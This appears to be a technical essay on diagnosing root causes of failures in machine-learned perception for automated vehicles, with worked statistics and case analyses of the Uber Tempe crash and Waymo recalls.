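One test of the method used 202,599 portraits of celebrities that already had correct labels. An image classifier recognised a person in 94.4% of the portraits, but the seven groups on which it did worst all consisted of people in hats. For women in hats, the estimated error rate was 38% before correction and 61% after it, while the true rate was 69%. The correction can also make the estimate too high, as it did for beardless people in hats, where it gave 69% when the true rate was 51%.

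The classifier often classified these portraits as "artifact", probably because it treated the hat as the main object. Overlapping labels in its training data plausibly explain this, since a picture of a person holding something may be labeled as the object rather than as "person".

The method also found weaknesses in models for driving. One detector missed about 6% of pedestrians overall but about 22% of those in a group that made up 14% of the pedestrians in the test. Another model missed about 1.5% overall but 10.5% in a group that made up 9%. Skin colour, clothing colour and how much of the person was hidden recurred in the descriptions of these two models' weak groups.

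The search can only find weaknesses linked to properties that somebody listed. If the list omits snow, the search will not identify snow as a weakness, even if the detector misses many snowy signs. The search also finds correlations, and Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest a later root-cause analysis to separate them from causes. For example, if most of the snowy signs in the test images are also in shade, the search may identify snow as the weakness when shade is the cause. Engineers can check by clearing the snow and photographing the same signs in the same light.

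### Why the last step is hard

Even when the engineers know that the detector is weak on snowy signs, they may struggle to find out what made it weak.

**A network's behaviour is spread over many weights.** *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Jahan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) notes that a network may have millions or billions of parameters, and that a single value may mean little. Burton lists this lack of explainability among the factors that limit causal analysis.

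A failure can have several causes, each sufficient to produce it. Suppose the training set contains no snowy signs, and the team also shrinks every image so much that half a sign covers only a few pixels. Either problem alone would make the detector miss a snowy sign.

| | Small images | Larger images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No snowy signs in training | Missed | Missed |
| Snowy signs in training | Missed | Found |

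When an error has two causes and correcting either one alone would not have prevented it, the search for a single root cause fails. An engineer who tries one change at a time sees no improvement and may wrongly rule out both causes. The team has to test the changes together and record both causes.

**Retraining changes more than the suspected cause.** *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that randomness in training can yield different models from the same dataset, so a detector retrained with added images may find the snowy sign by luck. Engineers can use the same seed, the number that determines the random choices, but adding images still changes which images the model sees at each step.

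A bug and a data gap can look the same. Suppose the team collected 2,000 snowy images in Tromsø and put the town's name in every file name, but the training program silently skips files whose names contain letters outside the English alphabet. The team can't distinguish this bug from a gap in the data by testing the model, but they can by counting the images the program read.

### A counterfactual test

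The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to remove it, retrain, and see whether the failure goes away. Training is partly random, so engineers need to train several models for each condition.

The numbers in the following example are invented. The team suspects that the detector saw too few snowy signs. It sets aside 200 test images of half-covered signs and trains five models with different seeds on each of three datasets. The dataset with extra clear signs is a control to show whether any improvement comes from the snowy images or from having more images.

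| Training data | Misses out of 200, by model | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 109, 113, 118, 124, 131 | 119 | 8.7 |
| Original and 500 clear signs | 104, 115, 118, 121, 127 | 117 | 8.5 |
| Original and 500 snowy signs | 38, 42, 49, 55, 61 | 49 | 9.4 |

The models trained with additional snowy signs miss 68 fewer signs on average than the control models. The standard error of this difference is the square root of (8.5² + 9.4²)/5, or about 5.7, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55 to 81. Variation between seeds cannot plausibly explain a difference that large.

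A smaller effect would be harder to establish. If the difference were only 7 misses, the interval would run from about −6 to 20, and the team could not tell whether the change had helped. With the same spread between seeds, the team would need about 40 models per condition to reduce the standard error to 2. Comparing single models is even less reliable. A team that happened to train an original model with 109 misses and a control model with 127 might conclude that extra pictures of clear signs do harm.

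The test supports the suspicion about snow, but the improved models still miss 49 of the 200 signs, so there must be other causes. The test also does not show why the original models were trained on too few snowy signs. Adding 500 images with ordinary file names would improve the detector even if the program had skipped 2,000 others. To test for that bug, the team has to repair the program and retrain on the original dataset. It should also run every new model through the full set of tests, in case performance has worsened in other conditions.

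### Diagnosing a faulty training program

Testing every possible cause in this way would take too long, so researchers have built tools that point to likely causes. Jahan and colleagues developed DEFault, which monitors a network during training and predicts whether the program contains a fault and, if so, what kind.

DEFault's training examples came from 60 faulty programs on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask for help. These programs were repaired, and faults were then inserted automatically to produce 14,652 programs. Each one was retrained 15 times because training is random. A changed program counted as faulty if its accuracy was significantly worse than the original's across these runs, which is the same logic as the counterfactual test.

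DEFault covers seven kinds of fault:

- hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose for training, such as how many times to go through the data
- the loss function, which measures how wrong an output is
- activation functions, which shape each artificial neuron's output
- the number, size or type of layers
- the optimiser, which adjusts the weights
- the weights, for example their starting values
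- regularisation, which discourages the network from memorising its training data

DEFault correctly classified 97% of the test programs as faulty or sound and named the kind of fault with 92% accuracy. On 52 faulty programs from real projects, it detected about 94% of the faults but named the kind correctly in only 63%, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. When a program had several faults, naming one of them counted as correct. The abstract describes the 63% as diagnosing root causes, but the results table lists it under categorising faults, which is a less specific task.

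Detecting that something is wrong was therefore much easier than finding the cause. In a case study of a larger program, DEFault found all three kinds of fault but also reported an optimiser fault that did not exist. The wrong loss function had disturbed training much as a bad optimiser would.

Jahan and colleagues excluded faults in the data, so DEFault would not identify a script that mislabels images or skips files. It also defines a fault by its effect on overall accuracy, so a defect that ruins only the detection of signs in snow, which are rare, could easily be treated as harmless.

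### Estimating the influence of training images

Data-attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a 2025 review, defines this contribution as how much the prediction would change if the example were altered or removed. Measuring this exactly requires retraining the model once for each example, or about 52,000 times for the German images that Hawkins used. Methods that retrain on many subsets of the data typically need tens of thousands of runs too, according to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025).

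Most practical methods therefore approximate. Let f be the output of interest, such as the detector's score for the snowy sign. Each training image i has a weight of 1, and its influence τᵢ is the rate at which f changes as that weight changes. The estimated result of removing a set of images R is then:

f(without R) ≈ f(all images) − Σ τᵢ, summed over the images in R

The formula adds up each image's separate effect, so it can be wrong when images substitute for one another. If the dataset contains 50 nearly identical pictures of one snowy sign, each gets a score near zero because removing it alone changes almost nothing, yet removing all 50 could make the detector miss the sign.

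Researchers can check the scores by removing random parts of the training data, retraining, and comparing the predicted changes with the actual ones. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports such checks and finds that the validity of the scores depends on how the model was trained. The checks resume training from a saved state with the data in the same order, so the scores describe only that run, and the ranking of the data may differ with another random seed.

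Other evaluations found similar limits. In *f-INE* (2025), the scores from three widely used methods varied considerably when only the order of the training data changed. In *Integrated Influence* (2025), all three methods tested on a simple linear regression became less accurate as noise in the training data increased. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose estimating how an example changes the whole range of outputs across training runs, because an example can alter that range greatly without changing the average.

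An engineer can explain why the model in the car missed the sign using a score for the training run that produced it, but needs results across many runs to predict whether the next model will have the same weakness.

Attribution is better suited to finding bad images than missing ones. If a script labelled 300 snowy stop signs as background, those images may rank high among those that pushed the detector towards reporting nothing. If the failure comes from missing images, the method can't score them. It will still rank the images that exist, and an engineer could waste weeks studying the ones at the top of the list.

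### Causes that lie between components

The root cause may also lie in the connections between a model and other software. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents, systems in which a language model plans a task and uses other programs to carry it out. The researchers collected 13,602 closed problem reports and accepted code changes from 40 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and analysed 385 of them by hand.

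| Root cause | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data schema mismatch: one component sends data in a form that another does not expect | 101 | 28.0% |
| Dependency drift: an outside library changes and no longer fits | 79 | 21.9% |
| State management: components disagree about what has happened so far | 51 | 14.1% |
| Model interface: the provider of the language model changes how programs must call it | 42 | 11.6% |

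The shares refer to the 361 cases in the study's table of root causes, not to all 385. A stop-sign detector could also have a schema mismatch. If it reports distances in metres and the database of tracked objects uses centimetres, a sign 80 metres away appears to be 80 centimetres away. The model's distance estimate is correct, so retraining the model would not fix the error.

Some symptoms indicated their cause much more clearly than others. Of 28 installation errors, 26 came from dependency drift. When an agent ran without crashing but behaved strangely, the most common cause accounted for only 12 of 24 cases. A missed stop sign is more like the strange behaviour, because the software keeps running and gives no error message.

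How Shah and colleagues chose their cases limits what we can conclude from their percentages. They included only popular projects written mainly in Python, and 234 of the 385 cases came from frameworks, which developers use to build agents. They kept only resolved cases, so faults that nobody managed to trace are missing. They also used a language model, GPT-4.1, to filter out items that were not bugs, including reports that nobody could reproduce. On 68 items that people had labelled, the model was right 83% of the time.

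A sample of 385 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, but this covers only the random error in sampling from the 13,602 items. The study is good evidence of the kinds of defect that developers find and fix in such projects, but it cannot show how often agents fail in use or what share of failures comes from a weak model. One developer in the study's survey reported that many failures are answers that look correct but are logically wrong. Users may never report such an answer, or developers may close the report without changing any code.

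### When to stop, and what to record

Every cause has an earlier one. The training set lacks images of signs in snow because no requirement mentioned snow, perhaps because nobody at the planning meeting had driven in a snowy region. Burton gives no explicit rule for ending the search, but describes a cycle of analysis and improvement that continues until the safety argument is convincing. Burton expects that for many applications, the argument can't be made convincing without restricting what the system is supposed to do.

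Engineers may stop at a cause if correcting it reduces failures by clearly more than the variation between training runs with different random seeds, the remaining risk is acceptable, and going further back would not change what the organisation does. If a detector misses a snow-covered sign because its training data lacked such images, stopping at the missing images would be too early, because adding them repairs only this detector, while adding a requirement about snow also protects the next one. A review of who attends planning meetings may be worthwhile, but the engineers can repair the detector before finishing it.

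The team may also stop without finding the cause if the car no longer depends on the detector in the conditions where it fails. They might prevent automated driving whenever snow may cover the signs. This is safe only if the weakness is limited to those conditions. A program that skips certain files may also have skipped pictures of other things, so the team should first rule out such bugs. They can do this by counting the images the program read and checking a sample of the labels, which takes far less time than retraining.

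The record should let someone else judge whether the search ended too soon. It has to include every training run, because a team that reports only its best models hides how much results vary between random seeds. For the invented example, the record might contain the following, in addition to the details from the classification.

| Item | Entry for the snowy sign |
| --- | --- |
| Extent of the weakness | The original models miss about 119 of 200 half-covered signs |
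| Causes tested | Too few snowy signs: supported. Skipped files: ruled out by a count of the images read |
| Training runs | All 15 models, with their seeds, datasets and results |
| Causes not tested | Image size, alone and together with snowy images |
| Side effects | Results in rain, fog and glare before and after retraining |
| Unexplained failures | The improved models still miss about 49 of 200 signs |
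| Reason for stopping | The requirement now covers snow, and the car will not drive itself when snow may cover signs |
| Reasons to reopen the search | A missed snowy sign on the road, a change to the training program, or a plan to lift the restriction |

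## What real accidents and recalls show about classification

Accident investigators and regulators establish what a vehicle did and sometimes why, but they do not sort the causes into faults and insufficiencies. The classes below are therefore inferences from published facts. The companies keep most of the recordings, model weights and requirements that could confirm them.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

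At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with a driving system Uber was still developing, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

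| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
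| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; gradual slowdown planned |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no basis for calculating her movement across the road. The design also made no allowance for jaywalking. The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only by measuring the movement of an object it consistently classified as a pedestrian.

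The software then held back braking for one second, which was most of the time remaining. Uber had built in this delay for emergencies because it was concerned about false alarms. After the delay, the software braked hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

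The NTSB found that the probable cause was the distracted operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. These findings concern people and management, but the underlying facts fit several technical classes.

| Cause | Likely class |
| --- | --- |
| The classification kept changing and was never right | Performance insufficiency |
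| The design made no allowance for jaywalking | Specification insufficiency |
| The software discarded earlier positions | Specification insufficiency, or a systematic fault if a requirement called for continuous tracking |
| The software held back braking, and would not brake hard just to soften a crash | Specification insufficiency |
| The operator stopped watching the road | Foreseeable misuse |

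The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. This makes a hardware fault unlikely but does not rule out a bug, which often produces no warning.

The evidence for a specification insufficiency is unusually good because Uber knew about jaywalkers but didn't design the software to account for them. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block, and Uber's training prepared operators for jaywalkers.

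By a rough calculation from these figures, ignoring any delay in the brakes, a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left the car just enough room to stop, even under Uber's limits. The car was then about 47 metres away. Under those limits, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. The car would have covered 26 metres in that time and another 16 metres before stopping.

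At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. Braking immediately, without the one-second delay, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph under the same limits, because the braking force built up so slowly. With the build-up limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 24 mph.

Uber also replayed the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reported that the new version classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. If so, the sensors had recorded enough, and the weakness was in how the original software processed the data. But the new version kept the earlier positions of reclassified objects, dropped the one-second delay and included other changes, so this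 one replay cannot show which change made the difference.

### The Cruise crash and the articulated bus

In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Koopman and Widen, who do not name the company, write that the robotaxi braked hard but still struck the pedestrian. After stopping, it lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. The company tried to portray the crash as an unforeseeable freak event.

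Losing track of the person could be a performance insufficiency, if the sensors and models could not follow someone so close to the car, or a systematic fault, if the tracking code dropped someone it should have kept. Telling which would require the logs. The decision to pull over is easier to classify. Clearing the road is sensible after a minor bump, but here the car moved without first locating the injured person. The lack of a rule against this is a specification insufficiency, regardless of why the car lost track of the person.

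A robotaxi's crash into an articulated bus it was following comes closest to a plain software fault. According to Koopman and Widen, the system detected both halves of the bus, but the tracking system tracked only the front half and ignored the back half, which the robotaxi hit.

The detector had already found the part of the bus that the robotaxi hit, so more training images of buses would not have helped. Engineers would look for the error in the tracking logic, and a single test with an articulated bus could expose it. The error was a systematic fault if the design required the software to account for every detected obstacle in the lane, and a specification insufficiency if nobody had thought about articulated vehicles. An outsider cannot tell which it was without seeing the requirements.

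In the Tempe, Cruise and bus crashes, the system detected something and then lost or discarded information about it. Testing the detector only on single images would miss all three problems.

### Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

#### School buses

American school buses have a folding stop sign, called the stop arm, which the driver extends while children get on and off. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi did not stay stopped for a school bus in Atlanta. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December.

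Waymo's robotaxis had usually detected the school bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a bus set off again before it had switched off its lights or folded its stop arm. In the same description of the defect, Waymo mentions design features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles. This suggests that the requirement to wait for the bus may have conflicted with a requirement not to block priority vehicles, which would be a specification insufficiency.

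Waymo said it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

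Most of the school bus violations NHTSA counted came after Waymo's software update, which shows that the update did not end them, but not whether it made them rarer. NHTSA opened its investigation about a month before Waymo finished the update and closed it about a year after the update, so most of the violations could have come after it even if their rate stayed constant. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total is not public.

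At least one later incident may have had a different cause. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), an aggregated news report, describes a robotaxi that stopped behind a bus in January 2026 and drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. If that account is right, neither correcting code nor retraining a model would fully fix the problem.

#### Freeway construction zones

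NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and 13 events. Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in six events in Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes.

Waymo explains the defect by saying that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first explanation points to a performance insufficiency. The second would be a specification insufficiency if the designers had chosen those priorities, and a systematic fault if the software departed from the design. The form's field for the cause is blank.

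The remedy addressed both explanations. By 29 June Waymo had installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned construction and give them more remote help.

Similar events followed in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the latest incidents had occurred despite the earlier corrections.

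Waymo filed another recall on 19 November. It covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo halted freeway trips while it worked on a remedy.

The spring and autumn counts are similar, at 13 events in 38 days and 11 in 40 days. Without the number of freeway miles in each period, nobody outside the company can say whether the risk fell. Because Waymo changed recognition, priorities and operations together, we also cannot tell from the recurrence which part of the remedy was inadequate.

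#### Floodwater and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The resulting recall covered 3,791 driving systems. NHTSA (2026) describes the defect as software that may let the vehicle slow and then drive into standing water. Slowing suggests the system had detected the water, so the weakness may lie in how the system judges depth (a performance insufficiency) or in the rule for when to stop (a specification insufficiency).

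In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo identifies the affected systems as those in use before "operational changes" made the same day. The recalled version therefore ended with a change in how the company ran its cars.

The second recall of 19 November concerned police officers directing traffic. On 8 May 2026, according to AutoSpies, a robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the robotaxi moved off and collided with another vehicle. The triggering condition was the blocked view. If the specification did not require the car to obey a signal until someone cancelled it, the specification was insufficient. If it did, and the code lost the instruction, this was a systematic fault. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*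 in The Straits Times.

### Whether US defect law needs the distinction

NHTSA can obtain a recall without knowing which class the cause belongs to. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, a defect can be in performance, construction, components or materials. Koopman and Widen explain that, in practice, the agency looks for a specific behaviour, design defect or other issue that it can associate with a pattern of losses. It also enforces detailed federal standards, but these mainly concern conventional vehicle safety.

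One example is a driving automation system involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. The eventual recall was based on a pattern in which the system did not keep to its intended operating conditions or do enough to keep drivers attentive, and it did not depend on a reproducible defect. The recall over rolling stops even covered software that did exactly what its designers intended.

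Official recall labels don't reliably show whether a problem is a systematic fault or a performance insufficiency. NHTSA (2026) files the construction-zone recall under self-driving "software", although one of Waymo's two explanations is a failure of recognition. Counting software recalls as software faults would therefore put weak models and bugs in the same total. The construction-zone filing also lists an estimated 100% of the recalled vehicles as having the defect, which is consistent with any cause that every car shares, whether a bug or an insufficiency.

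A good average safety record does not excuse a defect either. Waymo says that its cars outperform comparable human drivers, but Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA has not historically weighed a vehicle's net effect on safety. The agency can act on one pattern of failures even when the overall record is good, much as an engineer should act on a detector that passes SR1 but misses every snowy sign.

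The distinction matters when the regulator judges the remedy. One repeat under the same conditions shows that a bug fix failed, but retraining a weak model may make the failure rarer without ending it, and a recall filing contains no acceptance criterion for the failures that remain. In the school bus query, NHTSA intends to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports" (quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The agency did not need to know those causes to begin the recall, but without them it can hardly tell an incomplete improvement from a failed repair.

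### How often the causes are mixed

The public evidence supports summarising some of these events as weak perception combined with a gap in the requirements or safeguards.

| Event | Evidence of weak perception | Evidence of a gap in requirements or design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tempe | Strong: the classification kept changing | Strong: no allowance for jaywalking, and restricted braking |
| Cruise | Some: the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian | Strong: it moved without locating the pedestrian |
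| Articulated bus | None: the system detected both halves | Possible: no rule for jointed vehicles |
| School buses | Little: the cars stopped or began to stop | Some: a possible conflict between requirements |
| Construction zones | One of Waymo's two explanations | Waymo's other explanation |
| Floodwater | Little: the car slowed | Some: it did not stop |
| Hand signals | Some: traffic blocked the view | Some: the car did not keep obeying the signal |

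The combination is clear in Tempe, likely in the Cruise crash and possible in the construction zones. In the school bus and flood cases, the cars apparently detected what they needed to and then responded wrongly. Missing safeguards are best documented in Tempe, where Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while the car was in automated mode, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection.

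The table probably overstates how often requirements were to blame. An outsider can describe almost any harmful behaviour as a missing requirement, but showing a bug requires access to the code. Public documents do not confirm a systematic fault in any of the seven events, though several could have involved one. The events are also not a representative sample, because each attracted an investigation, a recall or press coverage.

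## What evidence each class of cause needs

Outsiders could not judge Waymo's construction-zone remedy without the mileage. A developer writing a safety argument has both the mileage and the test results, but what the developer can prove with them depends on the class of cause.

### Three forms of evidence

| Class of cause | Main evidence | Example from the detector | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
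| Random hardware fault | Failure rates of the components | Tests of many memory chips | Design mistakes that all the chips share |
| Systematic fault | Records of development work as rigorous as the integrity level demands | Reviews and boundary tests of the brightening code | How often any remaining bug causes a failure |
| Functional insufficiency | Test results that meet validation targets, in support of an acceptance criterion | The detection rate on representative images | Whether the test images match the road |

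Failure rates suit hardware because identical chips fail at different times. If engineers run 10,000 memory chips for 1,000 hours each, they can estimate a failure rate from 10 million chip-hours of data, and they can calculate the rate for a whole computer from the rates of its parts. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that such calculations ignore design faults. Ten thousand computers with the same image-brightening bug will all garble the same snowy image, so running that image on more of them adds no information.

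For systematic faults in road vehicles, the ASIL sets the rigour and independence of development and assurance activities (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). IEC 61508 also attaches a target failure rate to each SIL. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) notes that, oddly, nobody has to demonstrate that the software achieves its share of that rate. The standard recommends development methods instead.

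ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they identify, which works poorly for perception. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes how BMW assured its first Level 3 system. That system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. If a requirement calls for detecting pedestrians within 50 metres and locating them to within 1 metre, enough testing will always turn up a violation, so the team has to decide how many violations it can accept.

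That decision is the acceptance criterion. ISO 21448 pairs it with validation targets, values a test can check. Werling and colleagues give the example of one failure to keep the lane per 1,000 hours for a lane-keeping system with an attentive driver, a rate that a manufacturer can demonstrate by driving.

### Burton's acceptance condition

The short form of Burton's condition, P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC, does not show how much each input counts. In full, the condition is a fraction:

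(Σ P(i) over all inputs i in I for which A(i) and G(i, M(i)) hold) ÷ (Σ P(i) over all inputs i in I for which A(i) holds) ≥ AC

| Symbol | Meaning | For the stop-sign detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | The set of all possible inputs | Every frame the camera could record |
| i | One input | One frame |
| A(i) | The input satisfies the assumptions | A stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres, in weather that the specification covers |
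| M(i) | The system's output for that input | The boxes and labels, after any later processing |
| G(i, M(i)) | The output satisfies the guarantee | The detector reports the sign in its correct location |
| P(i) | The probability that this input occurs in operation; over all inputs, these add up to 1 | How often cars meet such a frame |
| AC | The lowest acceptable probability | 0.95, from SR1 |

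The denominator is the total probability of all frames in which the detector has a requirement to meet, and the numerator is the total probability of the frames in which it meets that requirement. A common kind of frame therefore affects the result more than a rare one.

Suppose the detector misses the sign in 1% of frames in normal light and 10% of frames in low sun, and 5% of driving takes place in low sun. If signs are equally common in both conditions, the overall miss rate is:

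0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

The left side of Burton's condition is then 98.55%. Now suppose the company starts a service in which 20% of driving takes place in low sun:

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%

The miss rate has nearly doubled, although nobody has changed the detector. The detector still satisfies SR1, but if the limit on misses were 2%, it would fail once low sun made up more than about 11% of driving.

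The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the same effect in medicine. Training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones, so a system trained on images from a university hospital may make more errors at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

Burton considers it impossible to characterise P perfectly for a system as complex as an automated car. The team would need to know how often every combination of light, weather, road and sign occurs, including combinations that nobody has thought of. These frequencies differ between a commuter who drives west every evening and one who drives north, and they change when a city replaces its signs or the company enters a new region.

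In practice, teams count failures in a sample. Burton's measured failure rate is the number of sampled inputs that satisfy A but not G, divided by the number that satisfy A. This treats every sampled input as equally likely, so the sample has to contain the same mix of conditions as the road. If half of the test frames showed low sun, the detector above would miss 5.5% of all test frames and appear to fail SR1.

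Many test sets are unrepresentative on purpose. Hawkins adds verification images from the extremes of the specified conditions and from combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Such images are good for finding weaknesses, but the overall miss rate on them is a poor estimate of the miss rate on the road. The team should report a separate rate for each condition, weight these rates by how often the conditions occur, and repeat the calculation with other plausible weights, as in the low-sun example.

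### How many frames count as evidence

Suppose the detector finds the sign in 970 of 1,000 frames, or 97%. SR1 requires 95%, but a detector with a true rate slightly below 95% might score 97% by luck. The team therefore calculates a lower bound by a method that, over many repeated tests, would give a bound below the true rate 95% of the time. With p as the measured share and n as the number of independent frames, an approximate formula is:

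lower bound = p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 970 of 1,000 frames, the square root is 0.0054 and the bound is about 96.1%, which is above the required 95%.

This assumes that each frame is a fresh test. Salako and Muhammad warn that the assumption is approximate at best, because successive decisions by a car's software may depend on one another. Suppose the 1,000 frames are 20 frames from each of 50 signs, and the results for any two frames of the same sign have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the estimate then grows by a factor of:

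1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5

The 1,000 frames provide about as much information as 95 independent ones, so the lower bound drops to about 94.1%, below the requirement, although the detector and its score have not changed.

Recording more frames of the same signs would hardly help. Even unlimited frames of each of the 50 signs would be worth only about 100 independent frames. With 20 frames from each of about 104 signs and the same score, the lower bound would reach 95%. A validation target should therefore specify the number of different signs as well as the score. For example, a score of 96% on one frame from each of 2,000 different signs gives a lower bound of about 95.3%.

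The formula is also rough when there are few failures. The 30 missed frames could come from two signs, one missed in all 20 of its frames and the other in 10. An engineer should look at those two signs before relying on any formula, because if both were under snow, the detector has a weakness that the average hides.

The records also need to distinguish kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can allow or block a planned manoeuvre. In their illustration, it makes 50,000 decisions in one set of driving conditions and gets four wrong, intervening needlessly twice and missing a danger twice. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor might make cautious assumptions about the missing detail, but Salako and Muhammad show that even a conservative use of such coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

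Needless interventions are hard to count. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation, and the result depends on how they model other drivers' behavior.

### How many hours without a failure

An acceptance criterion for a whole vehicle is often a rate per hour. If harmful events occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, a team needs enough event-free hours to bring this chance down to 5% when λ is one per million:

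e^(−t/1,000,000) = 0.05, so t = 1,000,000 × 2.996 ≈ 3 million hours

One car would have to drive nonstop for about 342 years, or a thousand cars for about four months. A single event during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. By the same calculation, meeting Werling and colleagues' criterion of one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours would take only 3,000 failure-free hours.

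The 95% means that if the rate were above the bound, the chance of driving that far without a failure would be at most 5%, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. It is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

IEC 61508 sets bands of dangerous failures per hour for safety functions that operate continuously. The table compares the hours that Ladkin and Littlewood calculate for the upper limit of each band with the hours in Annex D of Part 7 of the standard. The Annex D figures, which *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces, are ten times as high because they correspond to the lower limit of each band.

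| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours for the upper limit, 95% confidence | Hours in Annex D, 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 30 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 300 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 3 billion |

### Whether a bug also has a failure rate

The division of evidence by class seems to assume that hardware and models have failure rates but bugs do not. Researchers in software reliability have disputed this for decades. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that a program is either correct or incorrect and does not wear out. But its surroundings supply inputs partly by chance, so its errors also arrive by chance. If the program receives K inputs per hour and each has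 a probability p of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is:

1 − e^(−Kpt)

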